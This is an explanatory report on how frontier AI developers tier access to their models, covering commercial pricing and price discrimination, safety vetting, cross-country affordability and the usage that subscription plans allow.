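# Access Tiers for Frontier AI Models and Who Benefits from Them

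## What access tiers are and why they exist

An access tier is a set of terms on which one group of people may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The terms cover who qualifies, which model they get, how much they may use it and what they pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, offer many tiers at once. A student on a free account, a subscriber who pays $200 a month and a laboratory that has passed a security check may all be customers of the same company but use quite different systems.

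Developers divide access into tiers for two reasons. Running a model costs money and customers differ in what they will pay, so developers sell commercial tiers with different prices and usage caps. Some models could also help people do serious harm, so developers keep those in safety tiers, open only to users they have checked.

### Tokens, plans and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Most people use a model through a chat app, either free or by subscription, a fixed monthly fee for use up to a cap. Software uses a model through an API (application programming interface). A program sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, and the developer usually bills for each token. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million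 written, and GPT-6 Sol at twenty times those prices.

Many models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much computation they spend on that. More reasoning tokens can raise accuracy, but they add cost and delay. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models how this setting is chosen. The provider picks a default, which matters only if users value the convenience of keeping it. Since many people never open a settings menu, two customers with the same model can get answers of different quality.

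Most of these arrangements don't apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download them and run the model without further permission. But running a large model requires expensive hardware. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers, electricity or staff. Much smaller models ran on a personal computer.

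### Commercial tiers

Faster answers cost more to produce. A model runs on expensive chips, which first process the whole prompt and then produce the answer one token at a time. In the second phase, the chips can serve many customers together in a batch. A larger batch spreads the cost of the chips over more people, but it slows each answer because the requests share the same memory.

In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) fitted this trade-off to two generations of Nvidia hardware and modelled a single seller offering a fast tier and a slow one. In 83 percent of the 105 configurations they tried, impatient customers chose the fast tier and patient customers the slow one, so the seller didn't need to identify either group. Two tiers earned 26 to 66 percent more profit than the best single tier where hardware cost was a significant share of a request's value.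 Where requests were worth far more than the hardware, one fast tier was enough. Developers do sell speed this way. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a mode that ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

Cost explains only part of the price differences between tiers. The rest is price discrimination, which means charging customers different amounts according to what they will pay. Suppose unlimited use of a strong model is worth $100 a month to a law firm and $20 to a student, and serving either one costs the developer $5. If the developer must set one price, it does best to charge $100, sell only to the firm and earn $95, because a price of $20 would bring in both customers but only $30 of profit. The student then gets no access, despite being willing to pay four times the cost of serving them.

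Now the developer adds a plan capped at a few questions a day, which costs $2 to run. The capped plan is worth $12 to the student and only $15 to the firm, which needs to ask many more questions. The developer prices it at $12. The firm would gain $3 by choosing the capped plan, so the developer can charge at most $97 for the full plan without the firm switching. The student now has access to a model, and the developer makes a profit of $92 from the firm and $10 from the student, for a total of $102.

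A more generous cap would reduce the developer's profit. Suppose the cheap plan costs $4 to run and is worth $18 to the student but $60 to the firm. At a price of $18, the firm would gain $42 by switching to it, so the developer could charge no more than $58 for the full plan, and total profit would drop to $67. The developer would earn more by withdrawing the cheap plan. A cap may therefore be tighter than the cost of computation requires, so that customers who would pay for a better plan don't choose the cheap one.

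Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, derived the general rule for two kinds of buyer. Unless the seller can capture each buyer's full value, it should design the cheap tier as if the low-value buyer's value were

w_L − (f_H / f_L) × (w_H − w_L)

where w_L and w_H are the low and high buyers' values and f_L and f_H are their shares of the market. With one firm and one student, the tight cap gives 12 − (15 − 12) = $9, which covers the $2 cost. The generous cap gives 18 − (60 − 18) = −$24, and no profit-seeking seller would offer it. In a later paper, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, match the parts of their theory to plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell. The match makes the theory plausible as an account of the market, though companies could have arrived at similar menus by trial and error.

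Whether tiers help customers depends on what the developer would have charged with a single price. In the example, the student would have gone without the model, so tiers help. If there were six students instead of one, the most profitable single price would be $20, and everybody would get the full model. Tiers would then move the students to the capped plan and raise the firm's bill from $20 to $97. The OECD (2018) reached a similarly mixed view of personalised pricing, a form of price discrimination that sets prices customer by customer. It can bring in poorer consumers whom sellers would otherwise neglect, but it can also leave consumers as a whole worse off.

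Some critics object to rationing AI by price. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn from knowledge the public produced, so selling their output only to those who can pay turns a public good into a private one. They also predict that access will shrink as demand exceeds energy and network capacity. That prediction is weak, because it relies on a thought experiment in which each phone user sends 60 requests a second at peak, and because prices for the cheapest models have fallen. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), between 2020 and 2026 the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices did not fall as steadily, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. The moral argument doesn't depend on the prediction,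 but it applies mostly to the gap between the cheap tiers and the best one.

### Safety tiers

Developers check who wants to use a model, and for what purpose, before they grant access, because price sorts customers only by how much the model is worth to them and can't screen out criminals. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software gives the same information to the engineer who will repair it and the thief who will exploit it, and the thief may be willing to pay more. Approval is separate from price, as with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology research. In September 2026 OpenAI set its price at 2.5 times that of GPT-6 Sol. Many research groups could afford this, but only organisations OpenAI had approved could buy access.

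Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company restricts a model out of caution or for marketing, because calling a model too dangerous for the public also suggests that it is very capable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that both interpretations have circulated for years inside and outside the companies. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and controlling where they work with a model. Its complaint is about accountability: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

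### From GPT-2 to the cyber models of 2026

The usual precedent is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February that the company would withhold the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size, and in May it described its plan as a "staged release", in which larger versions follow over time and people assess the effects of each. A medium version came out that month, a larger one in August and the full model in November.

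Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not know of every threat. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, lists what OpenAI had learned about beneficial uses among the reasons for the release.

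The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have prevented harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The record fits both explanations about equally well. The delay could not have lasted much longer in any case, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

A staged release is also easily disrupted when the last stage is a download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. An API avoids part of this problem because the developer keeps the weights and can cut a customer off. OpenAI (2020) gave that control as one of three reasons for putting GPT-3 behind an API, along with revenue and the expense of running so large a model, so the API served both safety and commercial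 purposes. Developers had to apply and wait for access until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist in the countries it supported, crediting better safeguards. The image generator DALL·E 2 went through the same stages faster, from 200 trusted users in March 2022 to open sign-up in September (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to everyone in November 2022, made commercial tiers familiar. Users overloaded it, Bloomberg reported, and it was costly to run. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered access at peak times and faster answers for $20 a month, and said the fee would help support free access. Three years later, OpenAI had three consumer subscriptions and planned to test advertising on the free tier and the cheapest plan. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites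 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and a reported 35 million subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, or about 4 percent of users.

In 2026, developers resumed vetting users for models good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, the US government itself began to restrict access.

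### From permission to benefit

Releasing a model does not ensure that people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability from access, which also depends on money, hardware, technical skill and whether the model is useful for the language and task at hand. To benefit, a person has to be allowed to use the model, be able to afford it, actually use it and then gain something from it.

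A small clinic that wants a model to draft referral letters and write discharge instructions in its patients' languages may not get access at all, because its country is missing from the developer's list of supported countries. Even in the United States, the clinic needs a privacy agreement before it can send patient records. Administrators of eligible organisations have been able to accept OpenAI's standard agreement through their account settings only since October 2026.

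Suppose the clinic sees 880 patients a month, and the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each. That would cost about $14 a month at GPT-6 Sol's launch price, and under a dollar on GPT-6 Luna. If high reasoning effort multiplies the written tokens by ten, the Sol bill rises to about $93. A clinic in a rich country would hardly notice these costs, but one with almost no software budget would. Both would also have to pay someone to connect the model to their records.

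A clinic that can pay for the model may still not use it, because the staff find its writing in the local language clumsy or nobody knows how to set it up. Even daily use may help little if referral letters go out sooner but the nearest specialist has a six-month queue, or if the doctor spends the time saved checking drafts for errors.

The share of clinics that benefit from a model is the product of the shares that pass each step, so removing one barrier has a limited effect. Suppose that of 100 clinics, 80 are allowed to use a model, 40 of those can afford it, 20 of those use it, and 10 of those benefit. If the later steps held at the same rates, a subsidy that removed the price barrier would raise the number that benefit from 10 to 20, but it would do nothing for the 20 clinics that aren't allowed to use the model.

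Six gates account for most of the places where people drop out.

| Gate | What it controls | Main reason for it | Step it can block | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The cost of a month or a token | Commercial | Affording | OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists US plans at $8, $20 and $200 a month |
| Usage caps | How many messages, tokens or tasks a user may send in a given time | Commercial | Affording enough use | The $8 plan allows ten times as many messages as the free one |
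| Location and ownership | Which countries' residents may sign up, and companies with which owners | Law, security and business choice | Being allowed | GPT-3 opened in 2021 only to developers in supported countries |
| Language | How well a model works in the user's language, and how many tokens it needs | None; it follows from how developers build models | Using and gaining | Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1; DeepSeek v3 covered dozens |
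| Vetting | Whether the developer approves the user and the purpose | Safety | Being allowed | GPT-6 Rosalind, for approved life-science organisations |
| Government permission | Whether a state lets a developer offer a model, and to whom | National security | Being allowed | A US order of June 2026 against foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models |

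## Comparing what the same plan costs in different countries

Price is the easiest of the six gates to measure, because developers publish it. But they advertise most prices in US dollars, and $20 is less than an hour's pay for some customers and several days' pay for others. To compare countries, one has to divide the price by what people there earn, and then check what they actually pay.

### List prices in December 2026

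OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a free tier, a standard plan at about $20 a month and top plans that start at about $100. OpenAI and Google also each sell a plan for less than $10, but Anthropic does not.

The Google prices below come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, and the ChatGPT Pro prices from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The ChatGPT Go and Plus prices come from *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) by Toolradar, a software comparison site that confirmed them in September. All the Claude prices come from *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that was updated this December.

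| US price per month | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Low-cost | Go, $8 | None | AI Plus, $4.99 |
| Standard | Plus, $20 | Pro, $20, or $200 a year | AI Pro, $19.99 |
| Top | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 | AI Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 |

The standard plans mostly leave out the strongest models. Anthropic includes its top public family, Fable, only in plans that cost $100 a month or more, and Pro subscribers pay extra each time they use it. Google offers Gemini 4 Carbon in its Gemini app only to Ultra subscribers, though Pro subscribers can use it in Google Search. Regular use of the best model therefore costs about $100 a month at both companies.

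A plan can also change while its price stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan from 30 October and introduced the $500 plan. According to 9to5Google (2026), Google cut the price of AI Plus to $4.99 in June, after lowering the top Ultra price from $250 to $200.

Software developers pay by the token. These standard API prices for each company's strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

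| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 |

None of the three price lists has a discount for poorer countries. OpenAI and Google charge 10 percent more to process data in a chosen region, which a bank or hospital may have to pay if the law requires its records to stay in the country. OpenAI takes 40 percent off some models for customers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer.

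### From price to burden

The simplest measure of affordability is the share of a year's income that a plan takes:

burden = yearly price ÷ yearly income per person

Comparisons often measure income by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. In rounded World Bank figures for 2024, GDP per person was $85,800 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $1,100 in Nigeria. An $8 monthly plan costs $96 a year, so its burden in Nigeria is 96 ÷ 1,100, or 8.7 percent of GDP per person.

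| Plan at the US price | Yearly price | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 a month | $96 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| $20 a month | $240 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 22% |
| $200 a month | $2,400 | 2.8% | 89% | 218% |

Each plan takes 78 times as large a share of income in Nigeria as in the United States. A $20 monthly plan for a Nigerian is equivalent to one costing an American about $1,560 a month.

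These incomes are converted at market exchange rates. Some comparisons instead use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country and makes India's income look about four times as large. But the $8 would also have bought about four times as much in India, so the price needs the same adjustment, and the plan still takes the same share of income. Adjusting income alone would make the plan look about four times as affordable as it is.

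Average income is still a poor guide to what most people can pay. GDP includes company profits and government spending, which don't reach households as pay, and a few high earners pull up the average. Suppose five people earn $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $2,700 a year. Their average income is $1,100, the same as Nigeria's, but four of the five earn less. The person in the middle earns $800, the median. An $8 monthly plan would take 12 percent of that person's income, compared with 8.7 percent for someone earning the average.

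The people most likely to subscribe are rarely the typical residents that the median describes. A software engineer in Lagos who earns $12,000 a year would spend 2 percent of that on a $20-a-month plan. To estimate how many people could afford a plan, it is better to set a maximum share of income and calculate the income required. The UN's Broadband Commission set 2 percent of average income as its target for the price of basic internet service. By that standard, an $8 plan requires an income of $4,800 a year, a $20 plan requires $12,000, and a $200 plan requires $120,000, which is well above the US average. A household survey can then show how many people earn enough for each plan.

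Phone bills are a useful comparison because they show what people already pay for a similar service. Jio, India's largest mobile operator, earned about ₹210 a month from its average customer in late 2025. ChatGPT Go costs ₹399 a month in India, so a customer who added it would spend nearly three times as much on phone and AI together as on the phone alone. Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone also has to pay for the data.

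Paying annually can also lower the price. Claude Pro costs $240 a year when paid monthly and $200 when paid annually. Only people who can pay $200 at once get the discount, and that is more than two months of average income in Nigeria. OpenAI doesn't offer annual billing for its Go, Plus and Pro plans, so subscribers to those plans can't get a similar discount.

### Local prices, free years and advertising

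OpenAI created ChatGPT Go for India, where it launched in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, or about $4.60 at the time. OpenAI did not offer a similar discount on its more expensive plans. My Mobile India's *ChatGPT Go Plan in India at Rs 399* lists Plus at ₹1,999 (about $23), and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted* lists Pro at ₹19,900 (about $227). Both prices were slightly higher than in the US, and India's 18 percent sales tax could account for the difference.

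At ₹399, Go costs about 2 percent of average income in India, compared with 3.6 percent at the US price. The local price brings Go roughly to the Broadband Commission's threshold, while Plus still costs more than four times the threshold.

When the plan spread to other countries, it cost 300 pesos in the Philippines and 1,400 rupees in Pakistan, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries*. Both prices were about $5, although average income in the Philippines is more than twice Pakistan's, so OpenAI was not setting prices in proportion to income. Go had reached 170 countries by its worldwide launch in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut*. OpenAI now also bills in Nigerian naira. If its naira price for Go is below $8, the burden in Nigeria is lower than the table suggests.

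A regional discount can shrink even when the local price stays the same. The Tech Outlook's *Google AI Plus Plan Now Starts at $4.99/Month, Down From $7.99* reports that Google cut the US price of AI Plus from $7.99 to $4.99 a month but kept the Indian price at ₹399. At the August 2025 exchange rate, the Indian discount fell from 43 percent to 9 percent. Google lets a subscriber share the plan with up to five family members, so a household of six would pay less than a dollar per person each month.

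Some users in India have paid nothing. OpenAI began offering a free year of Go there on 4 November 2025, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) notes that the plan then renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. Jio customers could get Google's Pro plan free, and customers of the rival carrier Airtel could get Perplexity Pro, an AI search subscription, free. Google has also given college students a free year of its Pro plan.

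Telecom bundles reach people who would never enter card details on an AI company's website, and they give customers a reason to stay with the operator. They don't help people whose phone plans don't qualify. The free years in India began to run out in November 2026. The number of people who then pay for Go will be better evidence of what it is worth to them than the number who signed up, though automatic renewal will inflate the count of paying users because some people will forget to cancel.

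Advertising can pay for free or cheap use indefinitely, and by June 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* said that Go "may include ads". But advertisers pay more to reach richer people. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada but less than $6, or under $2 a month, in Asia and the Pacific.

That could still be enough for a small model. Suppose a user asks 20 questions a day, and for each one the model reads 5,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes 500. This would cost about $0.45 a month at the API price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, and $36 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Advertising could plausibly pay for free access to the small model in poor countries, but it would fall far short of paying for the best one.

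OpenAI now gives both free and Go users unlimited everyday text chats, so Go's advantage lies mainly in images, files and data analysis. Go's price therefore matters less to someone who only wants to ask questions. Unlimited free chats may also help explain growth in poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that weekly users had grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The company points to its free and Go plans in the same passage. But OpenAI measures growth from July 2023, two years before Go existed, and user numbers can grow quickly in relative terms in countries that start with few users.

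### Resale, card requirements and taxes

A lower local price widens access when it brings in people who would not have paid the full price. Whether the developer profits from it depends on how many there are. A discount pays for itself if

N × (p − c) > (E + R) × (P − p)

where P is the full price, p is the local price and c is the cost of serving one customer. N is the number of new customers the discount attracts, E is the number of local customers who would have paid full price anyway, and R is the number of people in richer countries who get hold of the local price.

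Suppose a company cuts an $8 plan to $4.50 in one country, and the plan costs $2 per customer to run. The cut attracts 950 new customers, and 50 existing ones pay less. The company gains 950 × $2.50 = $2,375 from the new customers and loses 50 × $3.50 = $175 on the existing ones, for a net gain of $2,200. It would still gain from the cut if up to 628 customers in other countries bought at the local price instead of paying $8.

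Suppose a company cuts the price of a $20 plan to $10 in one country, and the plan costs $8 per customer to run. If the cut attracts 200 new customers, the company gains $400 from them but loses $500 on its 50 existing customers, leaving it $100 worse off even if nobody resells the plan. This would explain why OpenAI discounted Go in India but did not discount Plus or Pro. Plans that use more computation leave less room for a discount, and a bigger price gap between countries makes resale more profitable.

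Companies therefore try to limit each price to its own market. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Pro forbid customers to resell access or share their login details. OpenAI also restricts some promotional codes to certain regions or payment methods, and each code works for only one person. But a local company can legitimately build a service on an API and sell that. The model would cost it $0.45 a month, so it could charge much less than $8, although it would also have to pay for staff and support.

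Requiring a local payment method is a simple way to stop foreigners from buying at the local price, but it can also exclude the people the discount was meant for. Before ChatGPT Go, Indians could subscribe to ChatGPT only with a credit or debit card, which shut out many users, according to My Mobile India. OpenAI then accepted UPI, the phone payment system that most Indians use to pay from a bank account. Anthropic lists credit cards as the only way to pay for an individual Claude plan, so a lower price would not help people who don't have one.

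Many list prices do not include taxes and fees. Anthropic's prices exclude tax, and The Free Press Journal notes that Indians who paid OpenAI in dollars often incurred conversion charges. With 18 percent tax and a 3.5 percent card fee, for example, a $20 plan costs $20 × 1.18 × 1.035 = $24.43. That raises its burden in India from 8.9 to 10.9 percent. A discount of about 18 percent would offset these charges.

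Most individuals cannot ask for a better price either. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the company has no standing discounts on individual plans, though eligible nonprofits can get discounts on plans for organisations.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper and the best model does not

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of some scores has fallen much faster. Getting 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

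In a more recent example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Sol's price per token is 20 percent of Astra's, so most of the saving came from the lower price and the rest from using roughly a quarter fewer tokens. Cost per task is a better measure than price per token because it also depends on how many tokens a model uses. OpenAI made the same point when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

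Yet the best model has stayed expensive. On one of OpenAI's price lists from 2026, the top model was GPT-5.6 Sol, at a promotional $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. On a later list, its successor GPT-6 Sol cost half as much, but OpenAI had added a new top model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50. Customers who always wanted the best model therefore had to pay 2.5 times as much. Anthropic also introduced a more expensive model, Fable 5, which cost twice as much as its Opus models at launch, according to The Decoder. The later Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5 did.

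The price of an existing ability falls for two reasons. Developers learn to get the same results from smaller models, better chips and more efficient software, so the ability costs less to provide. Competitors also catch up, and some publish their models' weights, so a company that kept its old price would lose customers. A new top model has few substitutes, so its developer can charge closer to what the results are worth to a law firm or a bank. The model may also be larger and do more reasoning per question, which makes it more expensive to run.

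This progress has mostly given subscribers better models at the same price. ChatGPT Plus launched in 2023 at $20 a month and still costs that. The plan is much better now, but someone who couldn't afford it then benefits only if their income has risen or the improvements have reached the free tier.

If prices did follow costs, the income gap between two countries could be expressed as a delay. At a 13-fold fall each year, the time until a given ability takes the same share of income in a poorer country as it takes in a richer one today is

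delay in years = ln(income ratio) ÷ ln(13)

The delay is about 20 months for Nigeria, which has a ratio of 78 to the United States, and about 16 months for India, which has a ratio of 32. These estimates are rough because the rate varies between tasks and companies don't have to pass on their savings. Still, by these estimates, a price barrier for a fixed task such as drafting a referral letter may last a year or two, while income growth alone would take decades to remove it.

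The delay matters more when people compete. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect broad access to basic AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses. They argue that wealthier users can buy better agents and run more of them at once when agents negotiate with each other or compete for customers. A programmer in Lagos may be able to afford today's best model in 20 months, but a rival in Boston bidding for the same contract will probably be using a better one by then.

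## Working out how much use each plan allows

A plan's price is easier to look up than the amount of work it allows. Two ChatGPT users may have different models, which reason for different lengths of time and stop after different amounts of work. OpenAI and Anthropic show subscribers what share of their allowance they have used but don't publish its full size in tokens, so customers have to work it out themselves.

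### The limits behind a subscription

The simplest way to limit use is to cap messages. On the $20 Plus plan, OpenAI estimates that a subscriber can send its coding agent, Codex, 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 with the small GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because one message may require a one-line correction and another an hour of work. A weekly limit also applies, and a subscriber who reaches either limit has to wait or pay.

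In ordinary chat, the plan also determines which model a user gets and how much reasoning effort is available. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they choose the "Think" option for a hard question. Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol at up to High effort. Extra High effort and GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, require a more expensive plan.

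Some plans switch users to a different model when they reach a limit. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro messages, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Go users 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours before moving them to a smaller version. Someone who doesn't notice the switch may conclude that a question was too hard for AI when a better model could have answered it.

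| | Free | $20 plan | $100 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: model in chat | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, and a limited number of messages with Astra |
| ChatGPT: coding agent | Limited use, none in the cloud | Five-hour and weekly limits | Larger allowance, no five-hour limit |
| Claude: general limits | Five-hour limit that varies with demand | Five-hour and weekly limits | Five times the $20 plan |
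| Claude: Fable, the top model | None | Pay per use | Up to half the weekly allowance |

The Fable row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, and the free coding agent's restriction comes from OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The restriction matters because cloud tasks keep running while the user's computer is asleep. Without them, someone with an unreliable laptop or power supply can't leave a long job running.

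Context length, the amount of text a model can work with in one conversation, also varies. Anthropic offers up to a million tokens with its newest models on paid plans. A user with a smaller limit has to split a long contract or textbook into parts, and the model may miss connections between them. Long conversations use up an allowance faster because the model reprocesses the earlier text with each new message.

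API access has its own limits, usually on requests and tokens per minute, which rise with a customer's past spending. In 2025, OpenAI admitted API customers to its lowest paid tier once they had paid $5, and to its highest once they had paid $1,000 and 30 days had passed since their first payment. It also required a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted certain advanced models.

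Such a limit can hold back a new company even if it can afford the tokens. Suppose a tutoring service is limited to 500,000 tokens a minute and each question takes 5,500. It can answer about 90 questions a minute, so if 300 pupils each ask one at the start of a lesson, some will wait more than three minutes. Identity checks can also affect subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, only verified accounts on the $200 Ultra plan are exempt from the five-hour limit.

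### Counting tasks per month

One way to compare plans is to estimate how many tokens a realistic task needs and work out how many times a month each plan would allow it. For example, a programmer might give an agent 20 requests in a working day. For each request, the agent might read 50,000 tokens of new material, reread 800,000 tokens it has already processed, and write 14,000. It rereads so much because it works in many small steps and goes through the conversation again at each one. Developers cache that text and charge much less for it.

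OpenAI prices Codex in credits. For GPT-6.2 Sol, a million tokens cost 50 credits when new, 2.5 when cached and 250 when written, so one request costs

(0.05 × 50) + (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.014 × 250) = 8 credits

OpenAI puts a typical Codex task with this model at 2 to 15 credits, so the estimate is reasonable. Its dollar price list implies that a credit is worth about 4 cents. At that rate, the request costs $0.32, a day's use costs $6.40, and a month of 20 working days costs $128. OpenAI's own average is $100 to $200 per developer per month.

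| Paying by the token | Cost of one day | Days for $20 | Days for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.40 | 50 | 250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $6.40 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $25.60 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, though stronger models often need fewer. Codex also uses up the allowance or credits when it makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

For a subscription, the easiest method is to do one typical day's work and check how far the usage meter in the settings has moved. If the day used p percent of the weekly allowance, then

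days per month = 4.33 × 100 ÷ p

where 4.33 is the average number of weeks in a month. Suppose the programmer's day with GPT-6.1 Sol uses 40 percent of the weekly allowance on Plus. The plan then allows about 11 such days a month, far more than $20 would buy by the token. OpenAI's message ranges are roughly a third as high for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves three or four days. They are about 20 times as high for Luna, so the programmer could use it every day.

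The five-hour limit needs a separate check. Ten requests in half a day are within the lowest estimate of 15 for Sol. With Astra, a programmer with unusually demanding requests could reach the limit after five and have to wait for the rest of the morning.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* set the standard allowance on the $100 plan at five times that of Plus. OpenAI has since doubled the allowance on the $100 plan and left Plus unchanged. If the five-to-one ratio still held before the doubling, the $100 plan now allows ten times as much work as Plus, or about 108 of these days each month. One person working with one agent could not use that many, but someone running five agents at once could.

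The same method works for Claude, although Anthropic gives no fixed message count. If the programmer's day again used 40 percent of a week on the $20 Pro plan, the $100 Max plan would allow 54 such days instead of 11. Max subscribers would get fewer days with Fable, because they can use only half their weekly allowance on it and it uses that allowance faster than other models do. If it used the allowance twice as fast, they would get about 13 days. For Pro subscribers, a day with Fable 5.2 could cost about $26 extra, the same as with GPT-6.2 Astra and more than the monthly subscription.

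By contrast, a student who sends 40 short messages a day during a week of exam tutoring uses 1.4 million input tokens and 140,000 output tokens, if the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 for each message. That would cost $0.21 at GPT-6 Luna's API price and $4.20 at GPT-6 Sol's. ChatGPT's free plan has unlimited text chats, so it would allow as much tutoring as the student wanted, though with a weaker model than Plus provides. On Claude's free plan, the number of messages depends on demand, according to Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*, so the student might be cut off on a busy evening before the exam.

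Spoken practice has its own caps. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) allowed Go and Plus subscribers up to three hours a day, but gave Go subscribers a smaller voice model. The plans therefore differ mainly in quality for a student, but for the programmer they also differ greatly in how much use they allow.

### Availability, quality and quantity

In "Agentic Inequality", Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to agents into three dimensions. Availability is whether a person can use an agent, which depends on money, language and skill as well as on whether a company offers one. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and general behaviour. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. The paper treats quantity separately because a person with many agents is more like a manager with a workforce than someone with a better tool.

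The programmer's options fit this scheme fairly well. A free user has an agent but can't send it work in the cloud, so availability is partial. A Plus subscriber can use Astra for only a few days a month. A subscriber to the $100 plan can use it regularly and run several agents in parallel, perhaps trying three solutions to the same bug and keeping the best.

Under a shared allowance, using a better model leaves fewer messages. A Plus subscriber who chooses Astra gets about two-thirds fewer messages than with Sol. Faster modes also use up the allowance sooner. On the $500 plan, the Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra uses the included allowance at eight times the normal rate. Scoring each plan separately on quality and quantity would count the same allowance twice, because nobody can have the maximum of both. Counting tasks per month for a chosen model avoids this.

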